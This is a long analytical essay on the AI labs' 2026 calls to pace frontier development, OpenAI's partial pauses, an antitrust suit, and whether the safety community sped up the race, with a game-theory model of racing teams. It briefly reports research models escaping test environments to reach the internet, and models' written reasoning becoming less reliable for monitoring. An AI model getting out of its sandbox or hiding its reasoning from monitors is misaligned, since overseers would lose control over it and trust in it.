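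The seniority of the signatories is more impressive than the percentages. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Several signatories had moved between labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed as chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Jan Leike, who was at DeepMind when he co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, was at Anthropic when he signed.

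Zhao's signature shows that the worry had spread well beyond the safety community's usual employers. But on the day he signed, his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, Musk's AI company.

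OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement that members of their staff had signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought this made the statement less useful. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, but this one aimed to change the policy of a government that was unlikely to listen.

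### Why they asked the government

Many of the signatories gave the same reason for going to Washington. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

In June Anthropic had also said that it would probably slow down if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted in Lawfare, a legal publication. Nobody had a good way to verify a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed help to check that a slowdown was happening and to apply the same rules to everyone at once.

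Some signatories thought the labs could do part of this themselves. Schulman wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, expected the list to help, because coordination becomes possible once people at every lab can see that the others also want to slow down. His is probably the best account of what ties between labs could achieve. A researcher who thinks only his own colleagues are worried has little reason to hold back, but seeing hundreds of competitors' names on a public list may change his mind.

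But the many signatories held different views on slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI opposed slowing down while competitors kept going. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

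Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly, "It is their company. They could just stop." He was right that Amodei could pause Anthropic at any time, but the signatories claimed that a pause would achieve little if nobody else joined. That claim is more plausible for a long pause than a short one.

The US government, meanwhile, did not want that role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The signatories were making much the same argument about companies, but Bessent took it as a reason to keep going.

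### OpenAI slows down and Anthropic does not

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face hack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Right after the hack, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

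On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also began to monitor far more of what its models did internally, and estimated that this took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

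Four days before that announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that this reversed the companies' usual roles. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, though in their case Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, so Anthropic may have briefly stopped some work.

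OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic a fairly good opportunity to do what it had described in June. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the pause was only partial, that no outsider had verified it, and that OpenAI was fixing problems of its own. Still, Anthropic, the lab with the most signatories, did not use its main competitor's pause as an occasion for a longer, joint one.

OpenAI's pause seems to have had more to do with its own accident, safety policy and perhaps staff. Several senior safety people had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, the safety community restrained OpenAI through the job market, because researchers frightened by their lab can leave for a competitor. But this is one outsider's opinion, and OpenAI did not give the risk of losing staff as a reason.

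The pause also had limits. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A few days later it told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown. This does not necessarily contradict the announcement, since OpenAI had paused only some stages of training, but it shows that the company was trying to make its work safer without falling far behind.

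### Pachocki and Coxon

Pachocki (2026) went further than his company in his 6 September essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. One of his reasons was that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on its models' written reasoning to check what they were doing. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and that the labs' own safety policies would eventually become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

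Yet Pachocki also said OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He did not think greatly speeding up research was right for the field as a whole, and he had some power to reduce the collective problem he was describing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of the state AI safety laws, doubted that the company's lobbyists had got the message. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki had just named outside auditors as one way to enforce the standards he wanted.

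Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

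In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He says he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would eventually have to. He also mentions what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China.

That remark matters for the softening claim because many of Anthropic's founders and staff used to work at OpenAI. People who know a competitor well may trust it more, but they may also have better reasons to distrust it, or older grudges. Coxon had seen both companies from the inside, but he was at Anthropic too briefly to settle whether trust or distrust is more common.

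Two of his colleagues publicly supported him but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Carlsmith had also held views like these when he took a job at Anthropic, so it is unsurprising that one researcher who held them resigned while two others stayed.

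### The waiver and the lawsuit

By September politicians were also asking the labs to make a deal with each other. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores and legislators from California and Illinois warned that models might go rogue and urged the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with third-party verification. A California State Senate press release stresses that they did not mean the framework to replace legislation.

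American competition law makes such a deal risky, because an agreement among competitors to delay better products can look a lot like a cartel. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but it may not agree with its competitors to do so if the agreement harms customers.

Amodei raised this problem on 12 September, in an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would have to grant a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic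 had made on evaluators, and that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

Six days later four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. They cited the exchange of 12 September and traced the coordination back to *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's line about the waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one.

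The plaintiffs did not object to a lab slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their public evidence of an agreement looks weak. Four executives said they liked the idea of slowing down, but none is known to have promised the others how much to slow or when. Still, the suit may well make the labs' lawyers more nervous about private meetings, where a real agreement would probably have to start.

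Few people outside the labs liked the idea of a waiver. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption", which sounds like more than Amodei had described. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller thought the labs already had more legal room to cooperate than the debate implied, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes for joint safety work.

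Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it explains only part of the labs' behaviour. It left each lab free to pause alone or to support the compulsory audits that OpenAI was lobbying against.

Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI again paused alone, and as in August it did so in response to a failure of its own. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models between 20 September and 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Fortune reported the incident as another escape from a secure test environment.

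The two pauses weaken the claim that no lab can slow down by itself without falling behind. OpenAI paused some of its most important work for two weeks and then for another eleven days, and in November its best model was still about level with Anthropic's. But pauses this short provide little evidence about whether a lab could stop for a year, which is closer to what many people worried about self-improving AI have in mind.

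### Did effective altruists orchestrate the campaign?

The Trump administration attributed this agreement to effective altruism. In mid-September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, blamed the push for AI safety on a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, talked about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to the movement. Scribner (2026), who collects these attacks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, confirms that the movement has helped fund AI safety for years, but adds that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has ever identified as an effective altruist.

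The *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, made the most detailed version of the charge on 29 October. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, describes a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown, using *Pacing the Frontier*, the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. Much of the evidence concerns two non-profits that helped organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI:

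- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money to a political action committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic.
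- Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, had both accepted donations from Anthropic.

Hedley does have ties to the movement. Adler would be an odd agent for Anthropic, because he is the former OpenAI researcher who said that many of his acquaintances consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. The *Review* also calls him an effective altruist partly because he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. It describes *Pacing the Frontier* as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so later.

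Amodei had answered a similar accusation in August, when Sacks and others suggested that he wanted regulation to protect Anthropic from competition. He replied that it depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). Coxon insisted that the fears he described were "not a marketing stunt", and pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

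Some of the coordination is well documented, and most of it took place in the open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names both non-profits as organisers, OpenAI admits it helped with the wording, and AI companies lobbied for an exemption. The organisers had probably begun before the hack, since 1,134 signatures and the endorsement of two large companies would be hard to collect in a week. "Premeditated" may therefore be accurate, but almost any petition is planned in advance.

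There is no comparable evidence that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation, told Hubinger and Marks to support him, or wrote Pachocki's essay for him. Shared employers, friends and reading are enough to explain why these people hold similar opinions. The hack also gave people with no connection to the movement a reason to worry, and Lieu cited it when he introduced his bill.

The labs also showed less unity than the lawsuit and the orchestration charge imply. OpenAI paused in August, but Anthropic said it had no need to. When Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September, OpenAI had already been training its next, more powerful model for two weeks.

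## Whether the race would have started anyway

The labs that struggled to slow down together in 2026 might have started later, or not at all, without the safety community. Each lab needed something from the community's members, but some of those things were much easier to replace than others.

### The three foundings compared

The delays in this table are rough guesses.

| | DeepMind (2010) | OpenAI (2015) | Anthropic (2021) |
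|---|---|---|---|
| Intended role | The only team building AGI | A counterweight to Google | A safer competitor |
| What the community supplied | Legg, and the introduction to Thiel | Musk's money, and much of the argument for starting | The founders, early staff and much of the first funding |
| Nearest substitute | Another investor | Altman with other donors | Venture capital for the money, nobody obvious for the founders |
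| Likely delay without it | Up to two or three years | One to three years, if it started at all | Months for the money; no such lab without the founders |
| Later conduct | Failed to win independence from Google; slow to release chatbots | Scaled GPT, then hurried out ChatGPT | Held Claude back in 2022, wrote the first frontier safety policy, then moved to the frontier |

The charge of starting a race fits OpenAI's founders best, because they set out to give the field's leader a rival. DeepMind's founders hoped to avoid a race by being the only team, and Anthropic's founders joined a race that already existed, hoping to change how the others behaved.

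The foundings also depended on one another. Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, told Mounk that Anthropic's founders "kind of repeat the story" of OpenAI and DeepMind, because each lab began as the safer alternative to the one before. Without DeepMind, Musk would not have had the rival he feared most, and without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-3 team to leave and found Anthropic. Asking of each lab separately whether another would have taken its place therefore understates the community's combined effect. But the chain did not have to begin with DeepMind, since Altman's first email to Musk was about Google, which had its own AI laboratory.

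### The case that the race was coming

Much of the technology was old but lacked cheap computing power. *OpenAI* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), an issue of a newsletter on China and technology, includes an essay by Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond dates the first multi-layer neural network trained in roughly the modern way to 1967. Such networks received little attention until hardware improved and private laboratories, such as Google Brain in 2011, began training networks with many layers. Chips would have become cheaper even if no one had worried about AGI.

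The safety community had little to do with two technical advances of the 2010s, or with the competition among companies to hire AI researchers. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors at recognising images by a wide margin. Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, helped build it as a graduate student of Geoffrey Hinton's. The result convinced companies that the method worked, and they began to compete for the few people who understood it. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, whom the safety community never persuaded. Wink records in *Empire of AI*, a set of notes on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, that Uber hired 40 of about 100 AI researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, and that Google was offering Sutskever more than $2 million to stay. The second advance came in 2017, when Google's researchers published the Transformer.

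Curiosity also motivated some researchers. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in which Hinton told Nick Bostrom he expected AI to become a weapon against ordinary people. When Bostrom asked why he was building it, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Mallaby, who leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, gave Mounk a similar explanation. He called the founders "an enlarged version of all of us", since people are frightened by new technology and go ahead with it anyway. But curiosity better explains why people study AI than why somebody would spend a fortune on one enormous model.

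Many companies with weak ties to the safety community, or none, have since joined the race. Ben Cottier studied how the ability to build models like GPT-3 spread, and listed Google, Nvidia, Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Israel's AI21 Labs among the developers that had built one before ChatGPT came out. In May 2022 Meta released a model about as good as GPT-3 for other researchers to use.

The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Fortune (2026) places it only slightly behind the American models of the time and reports the claim that it cost just $6 million to train. That figure leaves out earlier research, but even a much larger one would be small next to what OpenAI and Google were spending. Moonshot and Alibaba have also become serious competitors. With these companies competing, the race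 would continue even if every founder with ties to the safety community retired.

### The case that it was not, or not so soon

The models in the last two paragraphs all came after GPT-3, so they show that many companies were able and willing to follow OpenAI, but not that any of them would have gone first. Epoch AI, a research organisation, credits modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google, the companies with the most computing power. DeepSeek's low costs fit this pattern, because copying an approach that works is much cheaper than finding out whether it will work.

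Google was the obvious company to go first, but it moved slowly. Its executives decided against building a single giant model and kept their chatbot private. According to Wink, Google's standards stopped it from training on transcripts of videos from YouTube, which it owns, while OpenAI used them.

Other large companies missed the opportunity too. Hao reports that researchers at Facebook asked for more computing power after GPT-3, but their leaders were not interested, and LeCun disliked OpenAI's approach of simply making models bigger. The researchers had to make do with what computing power they could find. Mark Zuckerberg deeply regretted this after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard in December 2022 how good GPT-4 was and demanded to know how OpenAI had built it with 250 people when Microsoft's research division had 1,500. In an account that Welch and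 Schneider quote, he asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?"

Welch and Schneider saw no hard structural barrier that would have stopped another team, in China or elsewhere. They thought OpenAI had two unusual advantages: patient investors, and leaders confident enough to make large bets. When an interviewer asked Altman in 2019 how OpenAI would make money, he said he had no idea. He had told investors that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Welch and Schneider did not think a Chinese investor would have accepted this answer, and Huawei was the only Chinese company they had come across that was willing to make decade-long, billion-dollar research bets. Public funding would not have filled the gap either. Hammond imagined asking a grant agency for $1 billion to train "a really big neural network", with no new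 theory and no firm plan, and thought the agency would refuse at once.

Hao, whom Wink quotes, concludes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". She argues that Chinese companies would not have gone first, and that even in Silicon Valley nobody else put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT showed there was a market. She thinks going first took OpenAI's rich founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

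The safety community probably influenced the race most through its ideology. For years it had argued that AGI was possible and that whoever built it might decide the future of the world. A billion-dollar project with no business plan looks foolish to most investors, but much more sensible to someone who believes this. The companies that held back had better hardware and more money than OpenAI, but their leaders did not share this belief.

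*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, also supports Hao's argument about China. It describes ChatGPT as a shock to Chinese developers, who then scrambled to build their own models. The Chinese government had announced a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, and commentators asked why the breakthroughs were not happening in China. The plan shows that China had ambitions before ChatGPT, but it came a year after a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, so the labs may have influenced it too.

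A reviewer of Mallaby's book doubts that the race was inevitable, and objects in particular to a line saying that competition with China made it almost impossible to contain the race among American companies. The reviewer is not sure whether the line gives Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's, but says the rest of the book seems to show Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer also points out that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are today have agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

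The dates support the reviewer's view. In 2015 the founders of OpenAI were worried about Google and Hassabis, and Chinese labs became close competitors only much later. China was a real obstacle to a long pause by 2026, but it cannot explain why the race began. Mallaby himself does not think China rules out an agreement. He told Mounk that on a recent eight-day visit to China he was struck by how much researchers and company leaders talked about AI acting against people's wishes. He called it defeatist to assume that the Chinese government would refuse to control dangerous models.

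### How much sooner?

Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Sundar Pichai gave a far shorter estimate for Google in October 2025, when he said that "in a different world" it would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

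Part of the gap between these estimates comes from the two men imagining different pasts. In Pichai's, OpenAI never releases ChatGPT, but it has already published GPT-3 and shown that scaling works. In Ellen's, there is no OpenAI, so someone else has to discover that and persuade an executive to pay for it. Pichai also has a reason to make Google's delay sound short. He said in the same interview that the chatbot still had a lot of issues, and that he was excited by ChatGPT because he knew "the window had shifted". That suggests Google was partly waiting for someone else to go first.

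In a more careful study, Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. He combined two readings of the trend in computing power with a guess from a researcher at a safety lab, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large models about a year early. Cottier thought GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more than anyone else. Its early arrival may have brought AGI forward by less than 11 months, since rivals may have caught up on some of the later steps anyway.

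How quickly others caught up with GPT-3 also gives some idea of the delay. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes Cottier's research, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and that Meta completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 after 23 months.

DeepMind, the fastest follower at seven months, also had roots in the safety community and was working partly for safety reasons. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team, told Cottier that the people who built Gopher had started scaling language models soon after he joined in October 2019, because they wanted to use them in alignment research. GPT-3 then gave them more reason to continue. If Irving and his memo had not existed either, the wait for a substitute might have been much longer.

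Ellen's guess still looks a little high for a chatbot. The engineers who left Google to start Character would probably have been just as frustrated at Google if OpenAI had not existed, although they might have found it harder to raise money. DeepMind was less likely to produce a popular chatbot. The Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* says that Hassabis spread his efforts across every promising line of research, and so missed ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, a hugely popular chatbot would perhaps have arrived one to three years later.

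### An earlier start, more competitors or different leaders

People who argue about whether the safety community "started the race" often have different effects in mind:

- **An earlier start.** GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed other companies what to do sooner than they would have found out for themselves. This leaves less time to prepare for AGI.
- **More competitors.** Anthropic's founders turned one strong team into two, which shortened the leader's lead.
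- **Different leaders.** Hassabis and Legg came to run research that people with no interest in AI risk might otherwise have run.

A person can bring AGI closer, add a competitor, or change how a company is run without doing the others. Publishing a paper on scaling may bring AGI closer without creating a company. A worried researcher who takes a senior job at Google changes its leadership a little but adds no competitor. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic probably didn't bring AGI closer, if he is right that other investors would have provided the money, but it may have changed what the company's leaders felt free to do in its first years.

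The argument that the race was inevitable mainly rebuts the charge that the AI safety community made it start earlier. Cheap chips and the Transformer make it likely that somebody would have built large language models by about 2025. But we can't infer from this whether several American labs would have been nearly level by then, or whether their leaders would have signed statements about the risk of extinction. Ellen's "few years" is also only an estimate of timing, and he needs a further argument to show that the world would have used those years well.

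### What two years would have bought

Suppose a new lab with careful leaders brings AGI forward from 2040 to 2038. Without the lab, a careless company would have built AGI in 2040. These dates are invented for illustration.

If the careless company built AGI in 2038, the chance of catastrophe would be 30%. The careful lab cuts this by a fifth, to 24%. But the careless company would not have finished until 2040, and safety researchers would have had two more years to work. The result depends on how useful those years would have been:

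| Each extra year of research cuts the risk by | Careful lab, 2038 | Careless company, 2040 | Effect of the new lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its size | 24% | 30% × 0.95² ≈ 27% | Lowers the risk |
| 15% of its size | 24% | 30% × 0.85² ≈ 22% | Raises the risk |

More generally, if the lab's care cuts the risk by a fraction c, the lab brings AGI forward by t years, and each year of research would have cut the risk by a fraction r, then the lab makes the world safer only if

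1 − c < (1 − r)ᵗ.

With these numbers, the two sides are equal when r is about 10.6%. If the lab had brought AGI forward by five years instead of two, it would do more harm than good if each lost year were worth more than about 4.4%.

So the value of a lost year matters as much as the number of years lost, and people disagree about that value partly because they disagree about how alignment research works. One critic, in an exchange under Ellen's essay, relied on the compute overhang argument that starting on language models earlier gives researchers less time in total but more time with systems that resemble AGI. The critic thought this was a good trade, but accepted that people who expect the solution to come from theory should prefer the delay, because theoretical work doesn't depend on having any particular model.

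The harm from speeding up AI also depends on when it happens. If GPT-3 and everything after it came a year early, safety researchers lost a year of working with models too weak for many of the techniques they wanted to test. But if competition shortens the time between a model that can automate some AI research and one that can automate all of it, researchers lose months with the models they most need to understand. Some preparation also takes time whatever the models can do, because legislatures are slow and new researchers need years of training. A year lost in 2020 therefore still did some harm, though probably less than a year lost now.

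The calculation includes only the risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to speed up medicine might accept a slightly higher risk to get AI two years earlier. Another forum commenter thought critics of Anthropic gave those benefits too little weight.

### Whether worried leaders are worth the acceleration

Ellen's critic granted that GPT-3 had accelerated AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought a world without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would be worse, because none of the leading companies would care about AI risk. The critic also thought telling worried people not to work on AI capabilities mostly changes who does the work. One employee more or less barely changes when AGI arrives, but a lab full of people who have never thought about the danger might behave very differently.

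This is a fairly good argument about individual jobs, but it is less convincing about founding labs, because the people who founded them or led the scaling of GPT changed the date by much more than an ordinary employee could. The critic accepted that Anthropic's leaders had brought AGI significantly closer.

Another forum participant defended Yudkowsky on similar grounds. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from finance or from a mercenary company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and so was relieved to see OpenAI and DeepMind in front. But Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers. DeepSeek later grew out of a hedge fund. The safety community got its preferred people into important jobs, but most of them ended up working for, or competing with, the kinds of company it had hoped to keep away from AGI.

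The argument for having worried leaders also assumes that the alternative was a reckless company. For several years the alternatives were Google, which cared little about extinction but was reluctant to release a chatbot, and Facebook, which would not pay to scale one. Leaders like these might have been careless about AI that escapes human control, but they would have been slow to build it. OpenAI's founders were in a hurry because they thought AGI could decide the fate of the world. That belief can make leaders more careful and more eager to start, so the community may not have been able to have careful leaders without an earlier start.

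Samin thinks Anthropic's participation in the race brings human extinction closer and makes it more likely. He advises people not to work on capabilities there, though he has no strong view on alignment jobs. Someone who replied to him wanted to separate whether the company's capabilities work makes humanity safer from whether its people care about humanity's survival, and strongly believed that they do care. That is compatible with Samin's charge. If Anthropic raised the risk despite its good intentions, then either its extra care did little to reduce the risk or the time lost to a faster race mattered a lot.

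A single lab would probably delay the field less by stopping now than it would have in 2020, when one team could put the field about a year ahead of schedule. In 2026 several labs are close to level, and if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its rivals would reach its current position within months. But safety researchers could use those months to study models that are starting to do AI research themselves.

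## Whether trust between labs can offset an extra lab

The softening claim holds only if the ties between labs made up for the danger of having more labs. In October 2013, two years before OpenAI began, members of the safety community published a way to work out how strong those ties would have to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on precautions to get there sooner.

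### The race model

The rules are simple:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster.
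5. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting precautions gains them little.

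Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams then have no reason to choose different values of s, so they all choose the same one and each wins 1/n of the time.

A team that adds a little safety makes its AI safer in the 1/n of races it wins, which is worth 1/n per unit of safety. But it also loses some races that it would have won, at a rate of 1/μ per unit. In each of those, it swaps its own win, worth s on average, for a rival's, worth s(1 − e), and so loses es. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost, 1/n = es/μ, which gives

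s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 if μ is at least ne.

Only the product of the number of labs, n, and their enmity, e, matters here, so trust can in principle offset an extra lab by lowering e. With μ = 1, two labs with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety. Adding a third lab cuts the safety level, s, to 2/3, giving a one in three chance of disaster. To restore complete safety, e has to fall to 1/3. If the third lab instead forms after a quarrel that raises e to 0.8, s falls to about 0.42 and the chance of disaster is 58%.

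The softening claim needs a slightly different comparison, because without the safety community the labs might have been strangers. Two labs with an enmity of 0.8 choose s = 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5%. With three labs and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is slightly lower, at 33%. In this version of the model, going from two labs to three lowers the chance of disaster only if the same network cuts enmity by more than a third.

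Such a large cut is hard to believe given how the labs began. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of distrust of an existing lab's leaders, so each brought some enmity with it. Researchers at rival labs wrote papers together and tested one another's models, so enmity between them may have been low. But executives decided when to release ChatGPT and Bard, so their enmity probably mattered more.

### What the labs know about each other

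Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they would seldom win otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is higher than 1.

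This table applies the formulas to the earlier example, with μ = 1. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

| What each lab knows | Two labs, e = 0.5 | Three labs, e = 0.5 | Three labs, e = 1/3 | Three labs, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 58% |
| Only its own | 56% | 63% | 55% | 71% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 40% | 69% |

Cutting e to 1/3 roughly offsets the danger added by a third lab, whatever the labs know about capabilities. But the labs are much safer if they know nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such information increases the danger.

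That conclusion is too simple for a network whose members hear about each other's progress. Real labs know something about their own strength, so gossip moves them from the second row of the table to the third, where the danger is lower. But learning a rival's capability can also increase the danger. With two labs, μ = 2 and e = 1, it raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and keeping secrets otherwise, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

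The formula for the leader is more worrying. If its advantage is 0.1 and enmity (e) is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles this to 0.4. But if the two labs are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions unless enmity is zero. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, so more trust between them would raise safety very little.

This extreme result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two rival states in which luck also matters. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. At very high m, the leader is certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

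Luck makes competitors more careful, because giving up safety no longer guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when races are highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little, and safer otherwise. In one of their examples, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6.

Decisiveness tends to be high when researchers know how effort turns into progress. The scaling laws that safety researchers at OpenAI published in 2020 gave labs much of that knowledge. Those researchers may therefore have made the race more dangerous, apart from any effect they had on the number of labs.

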